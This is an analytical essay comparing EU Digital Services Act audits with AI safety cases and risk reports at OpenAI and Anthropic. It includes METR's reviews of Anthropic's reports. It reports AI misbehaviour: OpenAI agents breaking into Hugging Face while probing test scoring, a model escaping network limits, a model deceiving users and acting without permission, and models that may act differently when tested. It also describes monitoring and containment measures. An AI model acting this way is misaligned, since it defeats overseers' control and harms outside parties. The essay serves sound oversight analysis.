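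The same approach can expose weak safeguards. In November 2026, the law firm Lewis Silkin reported a further preliminary finding against Temu in *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act*. According to the finding, Temu required test reports for only a small share of products and often did not check the reports it received. It also penalized individual stores, so a trader who lost one could keep selling through others. An audit that only checked whether a penalty system existed would miss this gap. Temu still has the right to reply.

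We can't tell from these cases how often auditors pass companies that the Commission later finds in breach. AliExpress's 2024 audit gave no opinion on the duties in question, and Temu had published no audit by December 2025. X would be a better comparison because FTI reached negative conclusions on X's risk duties, but the Commission was still investigating how X managed risk when Albert wrote in December 2025. The €120 million fine the Commission imposed on X that month was for breaches of transparency duties.

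### The auditor's incentives

Platforms choose and pay their auditors. X's change of auditor led Albert to ask whether a company can simply replace a critical firm with a more deferential one. The delegated regulation requires checks on the auditor's independence, but EU Reporter notes that the audited company has to carry them out.

Payment alone evidently doesn't stop auditors from reporting clear failures. Most platforms received at least one negative conclusion from a firm they were paying. Pornhub kept FTI after a negative conclusion on protecting children, and FTI gave it another the next year. Only X and AliExpress changed auditors between the first two rounds, although the Act does not require a company to keep the same one. Other EU audit rules force companies to change auditors periodically, because a long relationship can also damage independence. Payment is probably more dangerous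 where the standard is vague, since an auditor can then be lenient without saying anything false.

Another problem is that auditors sometimes give no conclusion on a duty because the Commission is investigating it. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received no conclusion on assessing and mitigating risk for this reason. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises members to withhold conclusions in many such cases, saying that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert thinks auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. The legal scholar Daniel Holznagel doubts that the law allows auditors to withhold conclusions this way, and the Commission had not formally addressed the question by the end of 2025.

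The auditors' reason for withholding conclusions is weaker than it looks, because an audit conclusion covers only the evidence the auditor examined. FTI reached conclusions about X during an investigation. If auditors generally withhold conclusions during investigations, which can last years, the public loses their opinion on the platforms where the regulator already suspects a problem.

Critics and auditors also differ over whether the risk assessments are improving. KPMG reports that companies' risk frameworks "matured" in 2025, while Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* finds no substantive change in how platforms understood and addressed risks to elections and civic debate. Both could be right if companies improved their procedures but left their analysis much the same. KPMG partly attributes the high number of comments to the "broad and subjective interpretation" of Articles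 34 and 35, and asks for more guidance.

### Where a benchmark can come from

The Commission had already given detailed guidance on one subject, the protection of children. Article 28(1) requires platforms to protect children's privacy, safety and security with "appropriate and proportionate" measures, which is about as vague as the duty to mitigate risk. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how to do this. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that most companies in the newest round compare their practices with the guidelines. Some of the 2026 reports had not come out by 1 December, so there is no overall count yet.

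Pornhub again refused to check the age of every visitor, arguing that checks would drive people to less safe sites and create privacy risks for adults. FTI rejected this reasoning and found the company non-compliant. An auditor relying only on the company's own standard would have had trouble judging whether age checks do more good than harm, but the Commission's guidelines gave FTI a stronger basis for a negative conclusion. The drawback is that the regulator has to decide what good practice is, as it would under direct rules, and these guidelines came more than two years after the Commission designated the first platforms.

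The Commission can also get a benchmark from the company itself. *Commission makes AliExpress commitments under Digital Services Act binding* describes specific promises by AliExpress, such as giving eligible researchers a dedicated way to download data. AliExpress must monitor for five years whether it keeps these commitments and whether they work, and make the results available to its auditors. It also reports to an independent trustee, which gives the Commission its views. Auditors can check specific promises much more easily than a duty to take "effective" measures. But companies offer such commitments to settle an investigation, so auditors usually don't have them until the regulator has already found reason to worry.

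## OpenAI's safety cases for training runs, and the argument for risk reports instead

Like AliExpress, OpenAI made its promises after something had gone wrong. In September 2026, two months after its AI agents broke into another company's systems, it published guidelines for the safety cases it wants to write before continuing its most advanced training runs. OpenAI's own managers approve these cases, so the guidelines give some idea of what a safety case can do without a regulator.

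### How AI companies took up safety cases

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) sorts the arguments an AI developer could make into four kinds. The developer can argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it if it tried, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or (for much more powerful systems) that credible AI advisers vouch for it.

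In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues suggested that companies could use safety cases for their own decisions and that governments could build regulation on them. They wanted developers to explain why a system was safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and they counted training as development.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, then helped to write templates for safety cases. Each template sets out the claims and reasoning for one type of safety case, and the developer supplies the evidence. An early one covered the argument that a model lacks the skills to add much to the risk of cyber attacks. A developer can't use that argument once its model has the skills. OpenAI may have reached that point in August 2026, when it had preliminary evidence that its then-unreleased model Astra met the highest threshold for hacking ability in the company's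 safety framework.

Companies have mostly taken up the voluntary half of the proposal. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic's policy called for an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models pursuing their own goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. The same comparison lists who reviews such matters at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and all the reviewers are part of their own company's governance.

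### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

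The agents did this during a test inside OpenAI. A safety case written just before the model's release would have come too late.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for work that could run code or reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards successful attempts. The model gets better at whatever earns the reward, including cheating that the grader doesn't detect.

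OpenAI also disclosed that it had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools. It had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous. This gap is similar to equipment missing from an offshore operator's list. An auditor who checked only the runs and tests that were monitored could have passed the monitoring.

On 20 September a research model in training got through a gap in the network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI published the guidelines on 28 September, during the halt.

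### What the guidelines ask for

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complications that make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, and leave out the use of finished models inside and outside the company.

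The first group of guidelines deals with technical safeguards, which come in three kinds:

- Alignment work tries to make the model behave as its developers intend. Staff check the training tasks and graders so that a run does not reward cheating, and test the model for misbehaviour. They also track whether it recognises tests, since it might behave well only during them, and set thresholds that block a run.
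- Containment keeps the model in an isolated environment. OpenAI wants to use its own models to attack these environments and find the gaps.
- Monitoring looks for misbehaviour as it happens, alerts somebody on call and pauses the run. It also includes keeping records of what the agents did in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz outlines the operational guidelines, which are about people and decisions. Staff write dissents as pre-mortems, in which they imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. The research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist approve the run. The documentation should describe the residual risk completely, and the company should be able to pause a run or go back to an earlier version of the model. More serious incidents go to more senior people.

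The last group covers investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaved. Investigators look for the root cause and examine how the company detected the problem. They write a postmortem and share it internally, and the company discloses the incident to the public.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers the AI industry, calls this a good list of aspirations but doubts it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would give the board and ordinary technical staff a veto too. He also wants OpenAI to count any attempt by a model to do something forbidden as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. The North Sea oil and gas industry similarly counts gas releases that never catch fire.

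### Reviews from training to release

On 18 November OpenAI described how it manages a model after training as well. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model moves from research to internal deployment, when employees use it for practical work, and then to external deployment. It needs a safety review before each move.

OpenAI's argument for safety changes between training and internal use. During training, OpenAI is less certain of the model's alignment, so it relies more on isolation and monitoring, and it now trains frontier models with no live internet access. Clymer and colleagues would call this an argument from control. Once employees start using the model, they may give it access to the wider internet, internal messages and the company's code. OpenAI then relies more on the model behaving well, which is closer to an argument from trustworthiness. An audit of the isolated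 training environment therefore gives little support to the decision to let employees use the model.

The post is vague about who checks these reviews. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, a group of its own leaders, and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. Under the company's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations.

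OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy California and EU law. The framework's risk procedures apply to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal use, so the company's promises about training runs may fall largely outside it.

### Which guidelines an outsider could audit

Some of OpenAI's promises can be timed, like the closing of an offshore valve. In August it set a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. By November, OpenAI also had a central control that could stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家. An auditor could run unannounced drills to time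 both the response to alerts and the central control.

A good result wouldn't show whether the monitor catches misbehaviour, because the first 30 minutes start only when the monitor notices something. HSE found the same weakness offshore, where operators tested valves without testing the detectors that should trigger them. To test the whole system, the auditor would have to stage misbehaviour and see whether the run stops. Even then, an adequacy assessor might object that an agent can do a lot of damage in an hour. The September guidelines partly address this by recommending automatic pauses.

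Other guidelines are also partly open to audit:

| Guideline | What an auditor could check | What would remain a matter of judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unalterable records of agents' actions | Whether records cover the whole run and resist changes | Very little |
| Isolated training environments | Whether skilled testers can get out | Whether a more capable model could |
| Checks on training tasks and graders | Whether staff made the checks, using a random sample | Whether they missed a way to cheat |
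| Approval by three senior managers | Whether they signed before the run continued | Whether they had good reason to sign |
| Written dissents | Whether staff had a chance to object and got a reply | Whether they felt free to object |
| Complete account of residual risk | Whether every known incident appears in it | Whether an unknown danger is missing |
| Postmortems and public disclosure | Whether each recorded incident led to both | Whether investigators found the real cause |

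Outside testing of single safeguards has already produced results. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with tighter security. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal system, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI runs its own campaign to find such vulnerabilities, so the finding is a good reason to have outsiders look as well.

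### Who outside OpenAI sees the case

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, goes through the terms:

- Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months.
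- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The terms name Transluce as a recipient of "safety case documentation". Transluce may not publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though training safety cases matter most for those models.

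Apollo's task comes closest to splitting a safety case into audits. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A safety case against covert subversion might rest on these claims, so Apollo's auditors will work through part of an argument, whereas the reader's guess was that reports would be split up so that each auditor checks a practice. Apollo's auditors can notice when two claims depend on the same weak evidence. For example, if models can hide their reasoning, finding no attempts during internal use is also less reassuring.

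OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from Apollo's two reports, including evidence behind the conclusions, but it can't ask for removals just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which Mowshowitz considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. So no outsider is assigned to audit most of the rows in the table. The assessors can criticise OpenAI in public, but the terms he describes give them no power to stop a run. They also have much less access than an employee, because their engagements are short and they can't read internal Slack messages or talk to whomever they like. OpenAI presents the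 arrangement as a first phase.

Three former employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, consider it a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI fired them within about a week of publishing the guidelines. Wang had co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme, after leading a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak up and to work with outside experts. OpenAI replied that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The three maintain that they acted within their jobs as OpenAI then defined them.

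### Greenblatt's argument for risk reports

In an earlier essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt argues, for three main reasons, that companies should publish risk reports and that outsiders should focus on them.

He doesn't expect companies to write safety cases that hold up against the risks he worries about most, and he thinks a company that couldn't write a good one would very likely proceed anyway. Readers would then learn more from the evidence than from the argument built on it.

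He also thinks that having to argue that a model is safe distorts researchers' judgement. They start to think like advocates, and feel more pressure to make the company look good if it won't stop anyway. Leveson made a similar complaint about safety cases in other industries. Greenblatt admits that a company could also play down the dangers in a risk report, but the people writing it would at least have the explicit job of presenting the strongest evidence on both sides.

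Finally, he considers existing safety policies extremely weak and vague. A company could fully comply with one and still be dangerous, so checking compliance is not enough.

Greenblatt's risk report would give outsiders more than OpenAI's assessors get. It would contain all the significant information the company has about its risks, redacted under a public policy that protects only important trade secrets and very dangerous information. Independent experts would review the evidence and the redactions, ask for more information, and say publicly whether anything important was missing. Ideally, outsiders with an employee's access would write the report. Greenblatt suggests that companies run pilots early, and he has some sympathy for requiring the full version only once AI can, for example, make algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast.

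He also states the best objection to his own proposal, which is that the burden of proof should be on the developer, and a company that can't show its system is safe shouldn't go ahead. Evidence will probably be thin, and companies can hide bad evidence or avoid looking for it. If a report then concludes that nobody has found compelling evidence of danger, the public will think the company may proceed, whereas if it concludes that the company can't argue that its system is safe, the public will think the company should stop.

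Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof. But he expects that asking for safety cases will mostly produce bad ones, and that pointing out that a safety case is poor won't persuade anyone to take drastic action. He also thinks employees who have to write safety cases will be less likely to look for signs of danger. He still thinks developers should admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety. They could also include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise.

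### Whether these are really safety cases

Safety engineers at the University of York have a different complaint. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises how AI researchers have adapted safety cases, and tries to bring them back towards the methods of established safety-critical industries. Ibrahim Habli also co-wrote the defence of safety cases against the charge of confirmation bias, so this criticism is friendly to the method. If they are right, some of the weakness Greenblatt expects comes from doing safety cases badly, and better engineering could fix it.

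OpenAI's guidelines are organized mostly by type of safeguard and procedure, whereas the offshore model starts from the hazards. A company could carry out every item in the guidelines and still have no argument that together they keep risk at an acceptable level. OpenAI acknowledges this gap, since it describes the guidelines as things that should be part of a safety case.

Even with established practice, some of the difficulty would remain. The offshore industry knew about fires and blowouts when it wrote its first safety cases, whereas the break-in at Hugging Face took OpenAI by surprise. The Nimrod's safety case was also flawed, even though it came from an industry with plenty of experience.

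### How the arguments fare against OpenAI's record

Greenblatt's prediction that companies would carry on regardless looks too pessimistic. In three months OpenAI paused training twice and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release. The model had deceived users about its actions more often than its predecessor and had gone ahead with tasks without permission. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, so commercial judgement may have played a part.

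His reply to the objection is more convincing. OpenAI stopped training after one model or group of models escaped, and it withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results. Both times, it acted on direct evidence of a problem, the kind that belongs in a risk report. There is no public example of OpenAI stopping because reviewers found a safety case unconvincing, though the process is only a few months old.

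The best evidence for the other side is OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI put it on hold in August until it had more evidence of alignment and had validated its safeguards, which placed the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it restarted the run on 28 August. A research model reached the internet 23 days later, though OpenAI has not said that it came from the same run. Either way, at least one of the safeguards that OpenAI had considered good enough to continue training was inadequate.

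The October restart also fits Greenblatt's worry. OpenAI resumed training three days after publishing the guidelines, while still working on a framework to put them into practice. It had added safeguards and cut off internet access, but the public can't tell whether anyone wrote a safety case for the restart or, if so, how good it was.

The claim about researchers' judgement is harder to test. The written dissents should help, because they give staff the job of looking for failures. But they depend on people being willing to object, and the two sides disagree about how the October dismissals affected that willingness. An auditor who finds no dissents in the file for a run can't tell whether the staff were satisfied or afraid to object. Private interviews would help, so the limits on whom the assessors may talk to are important.

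OpenAI has partly answered the complaint about vague policies by making specific promises, such as the 30-minute alert. But OpenAI wrote these promises itself, expects to revise them and can drop them.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed extending the burden of proof to the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Altman and Brockman pointed out that OpenAI had lost ground to its competitors because of the September pause, and that common standards would let a cautious company stop without falling behind. This supports Greenblatt's view that a company acting alone has a strong reason to continue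 even when its safety case is weak.

OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has published its own models' scores. Outsiders can't verify these scores because they come from the company's internal code. Even if developers bear the burden of proof, they could therefore be the only ones able to check their evidence.

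## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

Since October 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has shown METR some of the information it withholds from the public and let METR publish opinions on its risk reports. METR has generally agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but it has not always thought the evidence in the report was good enough to show this.

### What a report must contain

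Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary safety framework. Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026 as version 3.0, which introduced regular risk reports, and had amended it four times by July. Anthropic deals with laws such as California's SB 53 in separate documents.

Each report has to cover:

- the threat models, and how Anthropic chose them;
- what its tests showed about each model's abilities and behaviour;
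- the safeguards in place and how effective they are;
- the residual risk from each threat model, and the overall level of risk;
- whether the benefits of the models justify the risk, and why;
- noteworthy cases since the last report in which safeguards changed or lapsed.

Anthropic has to state the overall level of risk in its reports, which Redwood Research's definition leaves optional, so the reports are partly safety cases. But Anthropic can conclude that the risk is high, and it promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

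Anthropic also promises either to keep its safeguards as the report describes them or to disclose noteworthy changes later. If a report describes a filter on all traffic and Anthropic then switches the filter off for one group of users, it keeps its promise as long as it discloses this in the next report. By contrast, an offshore operator that departs from the procedures in its safety case breaks the law.

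### Who approves it and who may read it

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic had released by a cutoff date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models, which only employees use, if Anthropic decides that they could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of either kind.

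Anthropic's experts draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then approve it. They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of the board. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if Anthropic's decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the risk unavoidable.

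Anthropic may redact the public version for reasons such as obeying the law, protecting its intellectual property, keeping dangerous information from attackers or protecting people's privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists and try to explain it briefly.

At least 200 employees receive the report without redactions. This is partly a safeguard against excessive secrecy, since these employees can object if the public version leaves out too much. Until July, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to receive the full text. They now get a version with minimal redactions, so fewer people can notice a misleading omission.

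The other amendments since February mostly concern thresholds and outside review:

| Version | Main changes |
| --- | --- |
| 3.1 (2 April 2026) | Clarified the threshold for automated research, and stated that Anthropic may pause development even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 (29 April) | Let the Trust request external reviews, and required its approval for the choice of reviewer |
| 3.3 (26 May) | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and refined the rules for updates between reports |
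| 3.4 (8 July) | Revised the threshold for automated research again, allowed the 30-day gap before publication, required disclosure of redactions, and let different reviewers take different sections |

### When a review is compulsory

Anthropic must get an external review of a risk report only when the report both covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. A heavily redacted report on a weaker model needs a review only if the Trust asks for one.

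A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. It can do so in two ways. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has three parts:

- AI capabilities advance, or Anthropic expects them to advance, at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help;
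- the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause;
- if the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so the rate has doubled when developers achieve an 81-fold gain in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate, because they might still have to wait for computing power.

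In July Anthropic also said that a model has not crossed the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but other things slow it down, so that the overall rate stays level. Readers had asked about this case.

Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also selects the reviewer, after consulting the board and with the Trust's approval. The reviewer must be experienced in testing dangerous capabilities, have no financial interest in Anthropic, and not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its success.

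The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board receiving it, with only the redactions that the law requires or that Anthropic needs to protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks the reviewer for public comments within 30 days. The comments have to address whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, and whether Anthropic's redactions are reasonable.

### Why reports replaced fixed commitments

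Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy a model unless it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 as keeping what had worked while making the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. Critics focused mainly on the removal of the earlier commitment.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and has defended the change, points out that a company may be unable to show either that a risk is low or that it is high. Suppose a model answers every question on a biology exam. The company can no longer claim that the model knows too little to be dangerous. But the exam doesn't show that a novice with the model's help could make a weapon in a laboratory, so the company can't show that the risk is high either. A commitment that forces it to stop in such cases may halt a harmless model. It also gives the company a strong reason to decide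 that the model hasn't crossed the threshold.

In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had not crossed the threshold then in force for automating AI research. But it said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. In a risk report, a developer can explain this uncertainty instead of only stating whether the model crossed a threshold.

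Anthropic gives two further reasons in the policy. If one company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections determine the pace of development, and the cautious company can no longer do research on the best models. Anthropic also found that specific lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid, because it could not predict which safeguards would be needed.

Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the new policy abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research took up the same burden-of-proof objection. The old policy required Anthropic to wait when nobody could show whether the risk was low or high, while the new one lets it proceed and describe its uncertainty. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief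 executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed flexibility. He also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as keeping its Mythos models from general release for about four months while it built stronger protections against hacking.

Anthropic still promises to delay development as needed in two cases. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own protections are weaker than theirs. But Anthropic concedes in the policy that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether either condition holds. Neither promise applies in the usual situation, where several companies are close in capability and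 none is sure how careful the others are.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, takes a position between the two. GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that Anthropic won't follow in practice, and it values the reports for their transparency. However, it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also points out that the reports still rest largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose about itself. External review is supposed to reduce that problem.

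### The pilot report on sabotage

METR's first review came before version 3.0. It covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which was written in October 2025 as practice for duties that the policy might later impose. Karnofsky was one of its four authors. The report considers whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might pursue goals of their own and do something that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

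A model could do this without attacking anyone directly. AI companies use their models for research on the next generation, so a misaligned model might tamper with its successors' training or with the evidence about whether they are safe. The damage could appear long after the model that caused it had been retired.

Bowman and colleagues concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. METR and a team inside Anthropic both reviewed their report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, along with other material, so METR could see what Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR endorsed the risk assessment but had doubts about some of the arguments and evidence.

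Because METR read drafts, Anthropic could correct mistakes before anyone else saw them. This is good for the report, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much difference METR made. METR's effect was easier to see in its next two reviews, because it published separate opinions on the text before and after Anthropic's changes.

### The sabotage report on Opus 4.6

Anthropic published the second report on 10 February 2026. When it launched an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. This meant it did not have to rely entirely on the subjective judgement that its models were still below the threshold.

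Anthropic again claimed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its argument was partly about how the model would fare against the company's security and monitoring, so METR had to consider those safeguards as well as the model's abilities and intentions.

METR used published evidence and its own tests of Opus 4.6. It had measured the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. It also had early results from evaluations it had not yet released. Anthropic gave METR five passages missing from the public version of the report and answered more than two dozen questions.

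A reviewer can learn from passages and answers like these how monitoring is meant to work, but not whether it worked every day. The review was therefore closer to an adequacy assessment than to a test of operating effectiveness.

METR agreed with the conclusion, though not with all of the reasoning. It published one opinion on the report of 11 February and another on a revised document that it received on 3 March. The revised document was not yet public when the March review came out. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to make similar changes to the public report, though not necessarily in the same words, and promised another review if the final text differed materially.

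### The claim about automated research

The third review, in May 2026, covered one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, its first under the new policy. Anthropic argued in the report that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. If AI does the work of a large research team, capabilities may improve faster than anyone can test them or build protections, which would make all the other threats arrive sooner.

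Anthropic relied partly on a survey that asked its own staff how far the model could do work like theirs, which seems sensible because they used the model every day and knew their jobs. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected that METR's earlier research had shown how difficult it is to get calibrated answers (ones that match the facts on average) to similar surveys.

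People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them, even just after using it. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but researchers asked how much a more capable model helps them could still misjudge it in either direction.

Anthropic had also miscounted one of the survey's answers. One answer can change how a small survey is interpreted. If just one of 20 respondents thinks the model could replace a researcher, the company can no longer report that its staff were unanimous and has to explain why that person is wrong. An auditor with the original responses could find a miscount in an afternoon, without knowing anything about AI research. But a correct count would not have answered METR's objection to using the survey.

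METR's other main criticism was that Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. Evidence that a model can't replace researchers does little to rule out such a speedup. For example, if a model can do eight weeks of a team's ten-week project overnight, the team is still needed for the other two weeks, but it can finish about five projects in the time one used to take.

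METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but concluded that the report did not adequately support this. These judgements are compatible because METR had run its own tests of Opus 4.6 and did not have to rely on Anthropic's survey. A reader with only the report had much less reason to be reassured.

As with the previous report, METR wrote two versions of its review. One covered the report as it stood on 27 April, and the other took account of corrections Anthropic was planning. METR again committed to looking at the final text and publishing another review if necessary.

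The conclusion also had a limited scope. It did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. According to the reply by Amodei that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic had its first models of that class in February. By the time METR published its review in May, Anthropic had therefore had more capable models for about three months, and these mattered more for automated research, since a company can use a model on its own research before releasing it. (The policy's rule on internal models is meant to prevent such gaps, but it leaves Anthropic to decide when an unreleased model is risky enough to include.)

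### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* describes the company's models as of 15 July. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the report is 186 pages long and has three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and the production of chemical and biological weapons. The essay describes the first as the most formally argued.

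The misalignment section rests on eight numbered claims. In the first four, Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the faults it knows about should do little harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting everything a model does. It also expects little harm from severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations. The next two claims concern safeguards that should catch a misaligned model. The seventh is that Anthropic has considered the right threats, and the eighth is that nobody is likely to have made a model misaligned on purpose.

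Anthropic calls this document a risk report but structured the section like a safety case, which makes the weak points easier to find. Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model has severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects everything it does. The report's reassurance therefore depends heavily on the claim that no such model exists. To use invented numbers, if the chance of such misalignment is 2% and the safeguards would fail 40% of the time, the combined risk is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. Halving either number would halve the risk. A company can try to reduce the safeguards' failure rate by improving its monitoring, but the chance of misalignment is largely a judgement about what its tests might have missed.

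Anthropic supports that judgement with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It considers undetected misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each of these grounds, and concludes that it is "very unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but a shared flaw would make the combined case much weaker. Anthropic says in the section's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This could be such a flaw, because a model that behaved well only when it noticed a test could make several kinds of evidence look better at once.

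Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment. A model might well catch errors in a long argument, but it can't provide independent evidence about whether models like itself are misaligned.

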